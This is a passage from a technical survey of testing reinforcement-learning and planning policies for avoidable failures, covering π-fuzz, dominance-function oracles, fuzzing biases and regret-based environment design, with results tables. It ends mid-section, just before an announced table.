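Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, his doctoral thesis, reports a second round of the same experiments. Both rounds averaged the results of eight sessions, each with a limit of 24 hours. These are the avoidable failures that the tool confirmed by trying harder versions of the failed test states:

| Game | 2022 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
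| Highway | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| LunarLander | 59.1 | 34.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The LunarLander policy in the thesis had a higher average reward (205 points against 175), which may be why it had fewer bugs.

Highway is small enough for a program to explore every possible run from a test state, so Eniser and colleagues could count the avoidable failures exactly. These averaged 79.8 per session in the 2022 experiments, and π-fuzz had confirmed 89% of them. In LunarLander, they reran the policy 50 times from both states in each confirmed pair. In 98% of the pairs, it failed more often from the easier state, so most of these failures did not depend on one unlucky seed.

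Testing the policy on easier versions of states where it had succeeded exposed far more bugs, about 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander according to the thesis. One test state can have hundreds of easier versions, so many of these bugs probably share a cause.

The tool also has a slower test for actual bugs, which estimates failure rates from repeated runs. It tries up to 500 harder versions of the test state and reports a bug if the policy fails less often from any of them than from the test state itself. In the 2022 Highway experiments it reported 553.2 bugs per session, against 588.7 found by the exact method. The totals are close, but some of the tool's reports could be due to chance. Suppose the policy fails in 10% of runs from both the test state and each harder version, and no policy could do better from the test state, so there is no bug. If the policy fails in 5 of its 50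 runs from the test state, each harder version has about a 40% chance of showing fewer failures by luck. With up to 500 attempts, a false report is almost certain. Enişer leaves proper statistical tests to future work.

The fixed-seed test doesn't have this problem and is faster. In the thesis, it took about half a second per state in Highway and LunarLander, compared with about ten seconds for the repeated-run test.

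### When rewards vary from run to run

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, extended the comparison from failures to rewards. In the new relation, a policy's expected reward from the easier state should be at least as high as from the harder one. They wanted an oracle quick enough to use during training, so that training runs could start from the states where it found bugs.

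A tester can't observe expected reward directly, and a single pair of runs can mislead. The oracle therefore runs the policy *N* times from each state, with *N* chosen by the tester, and pairs up the runs. It flags the easier state *s′* only if the reward from *s′* is lower in all *N* pairs.

If the rewards from both states follow the same continuous distribution, either state is equally likely to give the lower reward in any one pair. With independent pairs, the chance of a false alarm is (1/2)ᴺ, or about 3% when *N* is 5. A larger *N* reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real bugs. The last column below assumes a bug where the policy does worse from the easier state in 80% of pairs.

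| Number of paired runs (*N*) | False alarms when there is no difference | Chance of catching the real bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

The experiments used pools of 500 or 1,000 pairs. With *N* = 5, a pool of 500 pairs with no real differences would produce about 16 false alarms. An actual pool would probably produce fewer, because the policy often does better from the easier state.

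The rule is worst at detecting rare disasters. Suppose the policy always earns 10 points from the harder state. From the easier state, it earns 12 points in 90% of runs and loses 100 in the other 10%. Its average from the easier state is only 0.8, so this is a serious bug. But the oracle flags it only if all five runs end in disaster, which happens once in 100,000 attempts.

### Dominance functions

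In π-fuzz, a person has to decide what makes a state easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated this step for classical planning. They used dominance functions, which Torralba had introduced in 2017. Values are now costs, so lower is better. A dominance function *D* gives a number for each pair of states such that

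$$D(s,t) \le V^{*}(s) - V^{*}(t)$$

whenever a plan from *s* exists. If D(s, t) is 2, the best plan from *t* is at least 2 cheaper than the best plan from *s*. If it is −2, the best plan from *t* may be dearer, but by no more than 2. A value of −∞ means that the function gives no information about the pair.

*Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The tester knows a plan from state *s* that costs 5, and knows that the best plan from state *t* costs at least 2 less than the best plan from *s*. The best plan from *t* therefore costs at most 3, so if the policy's run from *t* costs 4, *t* is a bug. A tester who knew only that *t* was easier, but not by how much, would have missed the bug, because the run from *t* still costs less than the known plan from *s*.

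The table below includes this case and three others, all with a known plan of cost 5 from *s*.

| D(s, t) | Best possible cost from *t* | Policy's cost from *t* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 3 | 4 | Bug |
| 0 | At most 5 | 4 | Unknown |
| −2 | At most 7 | 8 | Bug |
| −2 | At most 7 | 6 | Unknown |

In the third row, *t* may be the harder state, but the comparison still works because the dominance function limits how much harder it can be. For example, *t* may contain an obstacle that *s* lacks, but going round it adds at most 2 to the total cost.

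To compute such a function, the program splits the variables that describe the planning task into groups. Within each group, it works out how far ahead one setting is of another by checking whether every move available from one has an equally good response from the other. It then adds up the results, so if *t* is ahead by 3 in one group and behind by 1 in another, D(s, t) is 2. The program compares the settings within each group only once per planning task, and afterwards comparing two states takes only a few additions.

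### Keeping a record of the best known costs

Eisenhut and colleagues first followed the design of π-fuzz, changing one variable of a test state at a time and running the policy from up to ten altered versions. But their policies, the action schema networks that Steinmetz and colleagues had tested, are slow to run, and ten versions were often too few to find a bug.

Their better method, the bound-maintenance oracle, reuses runs that the tester has already paid for. It keeps a record of the lowest cost known to be possible from each state and updates it like this:

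1. Run the policy from a new test state *t* and record the cost. If the policy doesn't reach the goal, the cost is infinite.
2. Compare *t* with every earlier test state, in both directions, and lower the recorded cost of either state where the dominance function allows it.
3. If a state's recorded cost falls below the cost of the policy's own run from there, mark the state as a bug.
4. Pass the improvement back to earlier states from which the policy went through the improved one.

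In the example above, *t* has a recorded cost of 3, and the policy's run from *t* has a cost of 4. Suppose the policy had reached *t* from a state *p* by an action of cost 1. Its run from *p* had a cost of 5, but a plan of cost 1 + 3 = 4 exists, so *p* is a bug too. Because step 2 works in both directions, a new run can also expose a bug in a state the tester checked earlier.

Any plan can supply a recorded cost, whatever its source. Eisenhut and colleagues added a short search from each test state. They also combined their oracle with Aras, the plan-shortening tool, and used a simple planner for states where the policy had found no plan. Sievers and colleagues later used other policies as well.

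These are the shares of test states that different oracles confirmed as bugs in six of the nine domains:

| Domain | Comparisons only | Short search only | Comparisons and short search | Aras or planner | Comparisons, search, and Aras or planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 0.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Gripper | 32.9% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
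| Satellite | 52.7% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 3.8% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 27.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

Comparisons were very effective in Satellite and almost useless in Floortile, Matching Blocksworld and Storage. Their value also depends on what the tester combines them with. In Gripper, adding comparisons to the short search raised the share of confirmed bugs from 64% to 84%, but adding them to Aras brought no improvement.

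Speed is the stronger argument for comparisons. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually found clearly more bugs than comparisons with a short search, but it took more than half an hour to catch up.

Computing dominance functions requires a complete description of the planning task, including every action's conditions and effects, and the method doesn't yet handle randomness. π-fuzz needs only a simulator and a person who can say which states are easier.

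### Driving systems and household robots

Comparisons also work when two situations are equally easy. Decictor, a method by Cheng and colleagues for testing driving systems, changes a scene in ways meant to leave the best route unchanged. If the car then takes a worse route, its earlier drive shows that a better one was available. The argument applies to both learned policies and hand-written planners.

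Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, tested agents that carry out spoken-style instructions in simulated homes. An example is "navigate to a basketball". They call a decision non-optimal if the agent completes the task but a cheaper sequence of actions would also have completed it. Their method changes a task in one of four ways, none of which should make it possible to finish in fewer steps:

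| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Send the agent towards another place first | Walk towards a different object for a few steps, then continue to the target |
| Replace one of its actions and let it replan | Raise the arm at step 4 instead of moving |
| Make the goal stricter | Pick up the pillow instead of just finding it |
| Change the decoration | Swap wooden furniture for metal and change the lighting |

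In one test, the agent SPOC, a trained neural network, had to find a toilet. It wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps. When Wu and colleagues gave it an extra place to visit on the way, it finished in 113. This second run also reached the toilet, so at least 254 of the original steps were unnecessary.

For the first two changes, the tester doesn't need to rely on a relation between different states. The altered run starts from the same place in the same home and reaches the original goal, so it is a better plan for the original task. This check is similar to the Lookahead oracle of Steinmetz and colleagues, which tries a short detour and then follows the policy.

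Wu and colleagues tested four planning models in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household scenes. They report an average violation rate of 31.9%, with rates from 18.7% to 67.2% depending on the model and task difficulty. A filter that favours tests likely to expose different kinds of violation improved the rate by 4.3%.

The comparison with other methods is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the method achieved a 16.8% relative improvement over the best of six baselines, which puts that baseline at about 27%. The introduction gives a figure of only 5.7% for four baselines. If that is their average, none of the four can have exceeded 23%.

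Even when a violation is certain, the agent may not have been able to avoid it. An agent that doesn't know where the toilet is has to look for it, and a sensible search can start in the wrong direction. The extra stop may have happened to send SPOC the right way. To show that SPOC's search strategy is at fault, a tester would have to apply the average standard over many homes with the toilet in different places.

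### When the relation is wrong

Enişer writes that π-fuzz, by construction, never reports an unavoidable crash as a bug. This is true only if the state that the tester treats as easier is in fact easier. Otherwise, V\*(s′) may be below V\*(s), the last step of the proof fails, and the oracle can report a bug in a policy that did as well as possible.

Eniser and colleagues tested a plausible but incorrect rule that a policy which succeeds from a harder state should choose the same action in the easier one. A policy can break this rule and still do well, because the easier state may have several good actions, and it can also obey the rule and crash later. Even with false reports excluded, testing with this rule found 40.3 avoidable failures per session in Highway, compared with 71.2 for π-fuzz.

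A relation that holds in a simulator can fail outside it. Removing a car makes the Highway game easier because the other cars don't react. On a real road, a slow lorry may be holding back a speeding driver, and without the lorry that driver would reach the junction just as the tested car pulls out. For the two-legged walker, Eniser and colleagues assert that smoother ground is easier but don't prove it. Smoother ground probably is easier in most cases, though a walker already falling forward might recover by catching its foot on a bump.

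A relation that is right for one testing objective can also be wrong for another. Lowering the ground in LunarLander gives the craft more time to avoid a crash, so the relation makes sense when the objective is to avoid failure. But suppose the objective is total reward, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and touching down earns 100 points. A landing after 200 steps is then worth 13.4 points. If the lower ground delays the landing to step 220, it is worth 11.0. The best possible reward has fallen, so even an optimal policy could appear to have a bug. A tester who switches from failures to rewards therefore needs to recheck every relation.

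The household tests have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues say a tester can change certain things, including decorative items, without affecting the best plan. But if a tester removes a large vase from a doorway, the agent may find a shorter path that was blocked in the original scene. The original plan would then look suboptimal even if it was the best one available.

Testers can sometimes check a report without trusting the relation. In a deterministic simulator, they can replay in the easier state the actions that succeeded in the harder one. If the replay also succeeds, the bug is certain, because those actions are a better solution than the policy found. This works well for a removed car or a new coat of paint, but not for the lunar craft, since actions that set it down gently on high ground may leave it hovering over low ground. If a replay fails, the relation may still be right,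 and the tester has to search for another solution.

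## Steering test generation toward poor decisions (2022 to 2024)

An oracle can take minutes or hours to check one test state. If a policy handles most states well, a tester who picks states at random will spend most of the testing time checking states without bugs. Testers therefore try to generate states that are likely to reveal bugs.

A search for failures can favor dangerous situations. For example, the crash-seeking fuzzer in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* keeps a start state if the run from it earned less reward than the run from its parent. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, steer runs towards states they estimate to be close to an unsafe one, then use an oracle to check whether the policy could have stayed safe.

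This makes sense because every avoidable failure is also a failure. But a policy can waste time without coming near any danger, and some long runs are as short as they can be. Suppose the delivery van needs at least 60 minutes to reach an address from a distant village, and the policy takes exactly 60. From the next street it needs at least 5 minutes, and the policy takes 11. A search that favors states far from the goal will select the village, even though the policy wastes time only from the next street.

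### The planning fuzzer

Steinmetz and colleagues generated the test states for their 2022 planning experiments like this:

1. Start a pool that contains only the problem's normal start state.
2. Pick a state from the pool at random, and a walk length from 1 to 5.
3. List the possible actions, and discard any that lead to a recognised dead end (a state from which no plan reaches the goal).
4. Choose one of the remaining actions, either with equal chances or with a bias, and carry it out. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the walk is complete.
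5. Add the final state to the pool, unless the novelty filter is on and rejects it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the pool has 200 states or five hours have passed.

Because the walks use only legal actions, the system could reach every test state. The walks are short, but they can start from any state in the pool, so the pool gradually spreads outwards.

Step 3 detects only some dead ends. It uses a quick calculation that assumes that once a fact is true, it stays true. If the goal is unreachable even under this assumption, the state is certainly a dead end. But in Spanner, where each spanner works only once, the assumption makes it seem that a worker with one spanner can tighten every nut. This is probably why about 140 of every 143 states in the Spanner pools were still unsolvable.

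### The policy-quality bias

Steinmetz and colleagues tried biasing step 4 toward states from which the policy runs for many steps. For each possible action, the fuzzer runs the policy from the resulting state and uses the length of the run as the action's weight. If three actions lead to runs of 10, 20 and 30 steps, the fuzzer chooses them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

If a run misses the goal, the fuzzer immediately submits the run's starting state to the pool and gives the action a weight of zero, so the walk doesn't continue through states where the policy has just failed. Continuing from there would fill the pool with neighbouring bugs or dead ends.

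The table shows how the bias changed the pools. It gives qualitative bugs, where the policy misses a reachable goal, as a share of all pool states. It counts only the cost bugs that an oracle confirmed, and gives them as a share of the states from which the policy reached the goal.

| Domain | Qualitative bugs: no bias | Qualitative bugs: bias | Cost bugs: no bias | Cost bugs: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
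| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 56.5% |
| Satellite | 16.9% | 85.7% | 38.3% | 74.9% |
| Scanalyzer | 4.0% | 28.5% | 13.8% | 16.3% |
| Storage | 21.0% | 44.5% | 17.1% | 23.4% |
| Transport | 17.7% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| VisitAll | 79.9% | 86.9% | 28.8% | 23.1% |
| Gripper | 0% | 0% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Floortile | 4.1% | 4.6% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9% | 1.1% | 53.5% | 60.0% |
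| Spanner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule for failed runs probably explains much of the large increases in qualitative bugs. The biased fuzzer runs the policy from every neighbour of the walk and makes each state where the policy fails a candidate for the pool, whereas the unbiased fuzzer adds only the last state of each walk. In domains without dead ends, every such failure state is a bug. In Matching Blocksworld, most of them are dead ends, and the share of qualitative bugs fell. The rule doesn't directly add cost bugs, and their share rose by more than 20 percentage points only in Blocksworld and Satellite.

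The bias is also slow to compute, because it needs a policy run for every action it considers. With ten possible actions and one-minute runs, a single step of a walk takes ten minutes. In Steinmetz and colleagues' tests on two Blocksworld and two Scanalyzer problems, the biased fuzzer took longer to find its first bugs but tended to find more in the end, and it took hours to get a meaningful result.

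### The novelty filter

A pool can contain many slightly different versions of the same bug. The novelty filter keeps a new state only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that no state already in the pool contains. For example, if the pool has states where the van is at the depot and others where the parcel is in the van, but none where both are true, the filter will keep a new state where both are true. Requiring an individual fact to be new was often too strict, and checking groups of three or more facts took too long.

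The filter usually had little effect on the share of bugs, but it made the bugs found more varied. Steinmetz and colleagues counted bug regions, which are connected groups of bug states. In Storage, the filter raised the average number of qualitative bug regions per problem from 1.1 to 7.1, even though the share of qualitative bugs fell from 51.3% to 44.5%. In Transport, the number of regions rose from 1.1 to 5.7.

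### Loopiness and surface

The policy-quality bias shares a weakness with steering by distance, since both would send the search to the village. To distinguish a wasteful trip from one that has to be long, the fuzzer needs an estimate of how long the trip should take. Schuler and colleagues got this estimate from a heuristic, which quickly approximates the distance between two states or from a state to the goal.

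Let *c*(sᵢ, sⱼ) be the cost of the policy's run from state sᵢ to a later state sⱼ, *h*(sᵢ, sⱼ) the estimated distance between them, and *h*(s) the estimated distance from *s* to the goal. The two biases are

$$\text{loopiness}(s) = \max_{i<j}\,\bigl[c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_i,s_j)\bigr]$$

$$\text{surface}(s) = \max_{i<j}\,\bigl[c(s_i,s_j) - \bigl(h(s_i) - h(s_j)\bigr)\bigr]$$

with zero in place of any negative result. Suppose the policy spends 10 steps, each of cost 1, between two states that the heuristic puts 2 steps apart. This pair has a loopiness of 10 − 2 = 8. If the estimated distance to the goal fell only from 9 to 8 over those 10 steps, the surface value is 10 − 1 = 9. If the estimate had instead risen from 9 to 12, the surface value would be 13. The fuzzer uses the largest value for any pair of states on the run.

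Computing the surface bias takes only one estimate per state, while computing loopiness takes one per pair of states, or 1,275 for a run of 50 steps. To save time, Schuler and colleagues computed loopiness for a random sample of the states, about 7 for a 50-step run.

Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) prove in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* that, with exact distances, the surface value of a run that reaches the goal would equal the gap. Loopiness can be smaller, because it compares the run only with other routes to the same end state. Suppose the van may finish at either of two depots, and the policy drives to the northern one at a cost of 14. The cheapest route there costs 11, but the cheapest route to the southern depot costs 8. The exact loopiness is 14 − 11 = 3, while the exact surface value is 14 − 8 = 6, the full gap. A practical fuzzer has to use estimates, because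 exact distances require optimal planning.

### Results from 2023

Schuler and colleagues gave each bias an hour per problem to generate up to 100 states. To limit the time spent running the slow networks, the fuzzer stopped each policy run after 50 steps and allowed 200 policy steps in total for each step of a walk. A combined oracle, which used state comparisons, a short search and either Aras or a simple planner, then checked the states. It confirmed these shares as bugs:

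| Domain | Equal chances | Policy cost | Estimated goal distance | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19.7% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 31.6% |
| Gripper | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 8.3% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Satellite | 75.0% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Storage | 35.6% | 64.2% | 41.1% | 67.4% | 56.0% |
| Transport | 70.4% | 82.3% | 71.9% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
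| VisitAll | 84.0% | 90.4% | 83.7% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

Steering by goal distance alone was no better overall than choosing actions uniformly at random, and in Satellite it was clearly worse. Steering by surface or loopiness produced the highest share of states that were bugs in every domain except Matching Blocksworld. In Gripper, all five methods were within a percentage point of each other because nearly every state was a bug.

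These shares compare equal numbers of states, because Schuler and colleagues cut every pool for a given problem to the size of the smallest. Otherwise a bias that generated most of its states on problems where the policy had few bugs would have looked worse than it was. But the shares don't show how slowly some biases generate states. In Satellite, choosing with equal chances produced 100 states per problem within the hour, while the surface bias produced about 37. If the shares in the table held for the full pools, those pools would contain about 75 and 35 bugs. In VisitAll, the same rough calculation gives 80 bugs for equal chances and 27 for loopiness. In Transport, loopiness leads by 88 to 70 because it produced almost as many states as equal chances did.

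After the states were generated, the oracle could run for up to two hours on each pool, so a smaller pool with a higher share of bugs can still save time overall.

### Results from 2024

Eisenhut and colleagues tested more domains and a second kind of policy, based on graph neural networks, which take objects and their relations as input. One new domain, Beluga, came from Airbus manufacturing. The task is to unload aircraft parts from a transport plane, store them on racks and deliver them to a factory in the right order.

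They renamed the 2023 loopiness measure the "detour" bias and used the name "loopiness" for a new measure, which takes the length of the policy's path between two states and subtracts the estimated distance from the later state back to the earlier one. If the van drives for 20 minutes and ends up a minute from where it began, the new loopiness is 19. In a domain without dead ends, a policy can fail to reach the goal only by going round in a loop.

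| Policy type and domain | Equal chances | Policy cost | Detour (2023 loopiness) | Surface | New loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNet: Beluga | 35.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 44.4% | 41.1% |
| ASNet: Blocksworld | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| ASNet: Elevator | 75.0% | 89.8% | 92.6% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| ASNet: Floortile | 11.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| ASNet: Gripper | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
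| ASNet: Matching Blocksworld | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| ASNet: Satellite | 67.1% | 83.8% | 86.0% | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| ASNet: Scanalyzer | 42.4% | 68.2% | 73.5% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
| ASNet: Storage | 47.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| ASNet: Transport | 62.1% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| ASNet: VisitAll | 67.6% | 81.1% | 85.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
| ASNet: Woodworking | 55.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% |
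| Graph network: Blocksworld | 34.9% | 34.6% | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Graph network: Delivery | 18.2% | 17.5% | 21.6% | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| Graph network: Gripper | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Graph network: Miconic | 34.2% | 32.3% | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Graph network: Reward | 39.6% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 45.8% | 41.5% |
| Graph network: VisitAll | 41.3% | 59.4% | 51.9% | 51.1% | 58.6% |

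The detour bias, one of the three shape-based biases, beat both simpler methods in 8 of the 12 ASNet domains and 4 of the 6 graph-network domains. Neither of the other two beat both simpler methods in any of the remaining domains, so the detour bias would have been a reasonable default for a tester who didn't know in advance which of the three would do best. Its lead over policy cost was often small, at less than 3 percentage points in Elevator, Satellite, Storage, Transport and Woodworking.

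Choosing uniformly at random did best in Floortile and Matching Blocksworld, which both have dead ends. The 2023 and 2024 fuzzers steer a walk towards any state from which they detect that the policy fails, and in these domains many such states have no solution. The surface bias with exact distances did far better, reaching 31.4% in Floortile and 66.4% in Matching Blocksworld on a smaller set of states, probably because an exact distance to the goal reveals every dead end.

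Elsewhere, exact distances helped less than might be expected. They raised the detour bias from 62.8% to 89.3% in Scanalyzer but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.6% in Elevator. They were so slow to compute that the comparison covered only the start states in Blocksworld. Since even near-perfect guidance usually brought modest gains, Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would achieve much more. He and colleagues later used different guidance, favouring start states where the policy does badly against a rival agent or where the policy's run is unfamiliar.

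### When the estimate is wrong

The practical biases use the FF heuristic, which, like the dead-end check, makes the simplifying assumption that a fact stays true once it becomes true. Suppose the van has to deliver a parcel 5 minutes away and return to the depot. The fastest possible run takes 10 minutes, and the policy achieves it. The heuristic estimates only 5 minutes, because it assumes the van is still at the depot after leaving and so counts no time for the return trip. The detour and surface biases therefore both give this optimal run a value of 5, and the fuzzer treats it as a promising place to look for bugs.

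The heuristic can also overestimate the time a trip needs. If a trip needs only 6 minutes, but the policy takes 10 and the heuristic also estimates 10, the detour value is 0 and the search may miss a real bug.

Neither error can produce a false bug report if the oracle that follows is sound, meaning it confirms a bug only when a better plan exists. No plan for the delivery and return costs less than 10, so a sound oracle will never confirm that state as a bug, whatever value the bias gave it. The tester still wastes time on the check and may miss bugs that a better-guided search would have found.

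Biased pools are unsuitable for comparing policies because each policy's runs lead the fuzzer to different states. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues therefore turned the biases off in *On Picking Good Policies* (2025) and tested every policy on the same states.

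## Using discovered bugs to choose and train policies (2020 to 2025)

Engineers can use the bugs they find to choose between policies or to train a better one. In training, as in testing, it matters whether another policy could have avoided the failure. A learner gains nothing from practising in a situation where every policy fails. One group based a training method on this idea in 2020, two years before Steinmetz and colleagues published their definition of a bug.

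### Building levels that somebody can solve

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to automate the choice of environments a policy trains in. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a program fills them in. Each completed environment is called a level.

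Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Another approach is to train a second network, the adversary, to build levels where the learner scores badly. But the adversary can maximize its reward by walling off the goal, which leaves the learner nothing to learn.

The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED, adds a third network, the antagonist, which attempts the same levels as the learner. The adversary's reward is the regret:

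$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_{\theta}(\pi^{A}) - U_{\theta}(\pi^{P})$$

Here θ is the level, πᴾ the learner, πᴬ the antagonist, and *U* the total discounted reward. Both score 0 on an unsolvable maze, so the adversary earns nothing. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the learner 0, the adversary earns 0.9. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary earns most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. The mazes therefore start simple and get harder as the learner improves.

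If the antagonist were the best possible policy for the level, the regret would equal the gap at the level's start. A weaker antagonist gives a lower estimate, and if both networks get stuck in the same maze, the estimate is zero even though a route exists. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues run both networks several times and subtract the learner's average score from the antagonist's best. When luck affects scores, the antagonist's best score may be higher than any policy could achieve on average, which is another case of the hindsight problem.

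They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible. If rewards also clearly separate success from failure and some policy solves every solvable level, the learner will solve them all. However, training may never reach that equilibrium.

In the experiments, the learner could see only a small area around itself. Dennis and colleagues tested it in mazes that they had designed by hand, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. These are the success rates in the two hardest:

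| How the training levels were made | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| By an adversary that earns reward when the learner does badly | 10% | 0% |
| By an adversary that earns reward for regret | 40% | 18% |

With five training runs, one unusually good run could add 20 percentage points to a result, so the exact figures are uncertain. A second experiment, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, gave a consistent result. The adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and the limit on its strength rose over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the limit no longer constrained it, the failure-seeking adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the regret-seeking adversary kept the task feasible.

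### When the estimate measures something else

Many later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the learner's own runs. Prioritised level replay, for example, generates levels at random and trains repeatedly on those with the highest estimates. Two estimates are common. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the score the learner predicts for itself from the best score it has achieved on the level. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the learner did better than it had predicted.

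Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The estimates are meant to favour levels where the robot still has something to learn, but maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its own score poorly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

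They propose scoring levels by learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's success rate. The first factor is the chance that an attempt provides a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. With a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, learnability compares with the failure rate and the gap like this:

| Level | Success rate | Failure rate | Gap | Learnability |
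|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the learner never solves it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner solves it half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Learner solves it nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Learner always solves it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting levels by learnability excludes impossible levels without anyone having to identify them, but it also excludes solvable levels that the learner never solves, where the gap is largest. That may be acceptable for choosing what to practise next, but it would make learnability a poor way to look for bugs.

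By default, the new method runs the policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from them. On the robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates across all levels. On each policy's worst levels, the new method did better than prioritised level replay and a related method called ACCEL.

Rutherford and colleagues also removed every impossible level, so that the failure rate equaled the gap, and trained a policy with the failure rate as the score. This policy performed about as well as the one trained on learnability. The same score worked poorly when they left the impossible levels in. They conclude that the theory behind regret is sound and that the problem is in how regret is estimated.

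Even exact regret can be a misleading training signal when the learner lacks information. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses "regret stagnation", where chance or hidden information stops regret from falling further. For example, a driver who can't see which lane a broken-down lorry is in will always do worse than one who knows, so an adversary could keep generating broken-down lorries long after the driver has learned all they can from them.

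### Two newer replies

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, still use regret but estimate it differently. Suppose a learner reaches the goal in 30% of attempts from the start of a maze. On one attempt it walks to a spot from which it would succeed 70% of the time, then wanders off. If the maze is deterministic, another policy could repeat the walk to that spot and then follow the learner's policy from there. The best possible success rate from the start is therefore at least 70%, so the learner's regret there is at least 40 percentage points.

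This argument requires the learner's true success rates, but in practice only the learner's own predictions are available, and these may be too high. An impossible level could then appear to have a large gap, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved.

The new estimate was tested in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the learner can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route. Prioritised level replay did far better with the new estimate than with either of the old ones, while training on learnability did poorly. Combining the new estimate with a program that builds the maze as the learner explores it gave the best results, but training took about four times as long.

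So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, do the opposite with unsolved levels and practise on them deliberately. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that safety is possible from that start, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is poor. Their method trains a classifier to recognise starts where safety is known to be possible. It then divides practice between three kinds of start:

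- ordinary ones;
- ones where the policy has been safe before but now does badly;
- ones where nobody yet knows whether safety is possible.

In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot was safe everywhere else, the method devoted a third of its practice to the gap, and the robot learned to recover there. PAIRED and the learnability method focused practice on the gap less effectively. Across their tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult starts than the best earlier method. The drawback is that some practice goes to starts from which failure is unavoidable.

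Neither reply has replaced the older estimates. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still chooses levels by positive value loss.

### Choosing among saved policies

Bugs can also help an engineer decide which policy to keep. Each round of training produces a new version of the network, and the last isn't always the best. For action schema networks, Toyer and colleagues stopped training once the policy had solved every training problem in 20 consecutive rounds, and kept that version. But those problems are small enough for a conventional planner to solve, and a policy that solves them all can still fail on larger ones.

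In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut and colleagues saved every version and tested each on up to 40 validation problems, many of them too large for the planner. The test score has three parts with equal weight:

- how many validation problems the policy solves from the normal start;
- the share of fuzzed test states from which it reaches the goal;
- the share of those states that a quick oracle confirms as bugs, where fewer is better.

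Each part compares the policy with the best version in that category. If a policy fails from a problem's normal start, the testers assume it fails on all of that problem's fuzzed states and skip them.

Eisenhut and colleagues used the score to choose among 240 versions, then evaluated the chosen policy on separate test problems. The table gives averages over four repetitions. "Best version" means the one that solved the most test problems, which nobody could know in advance.

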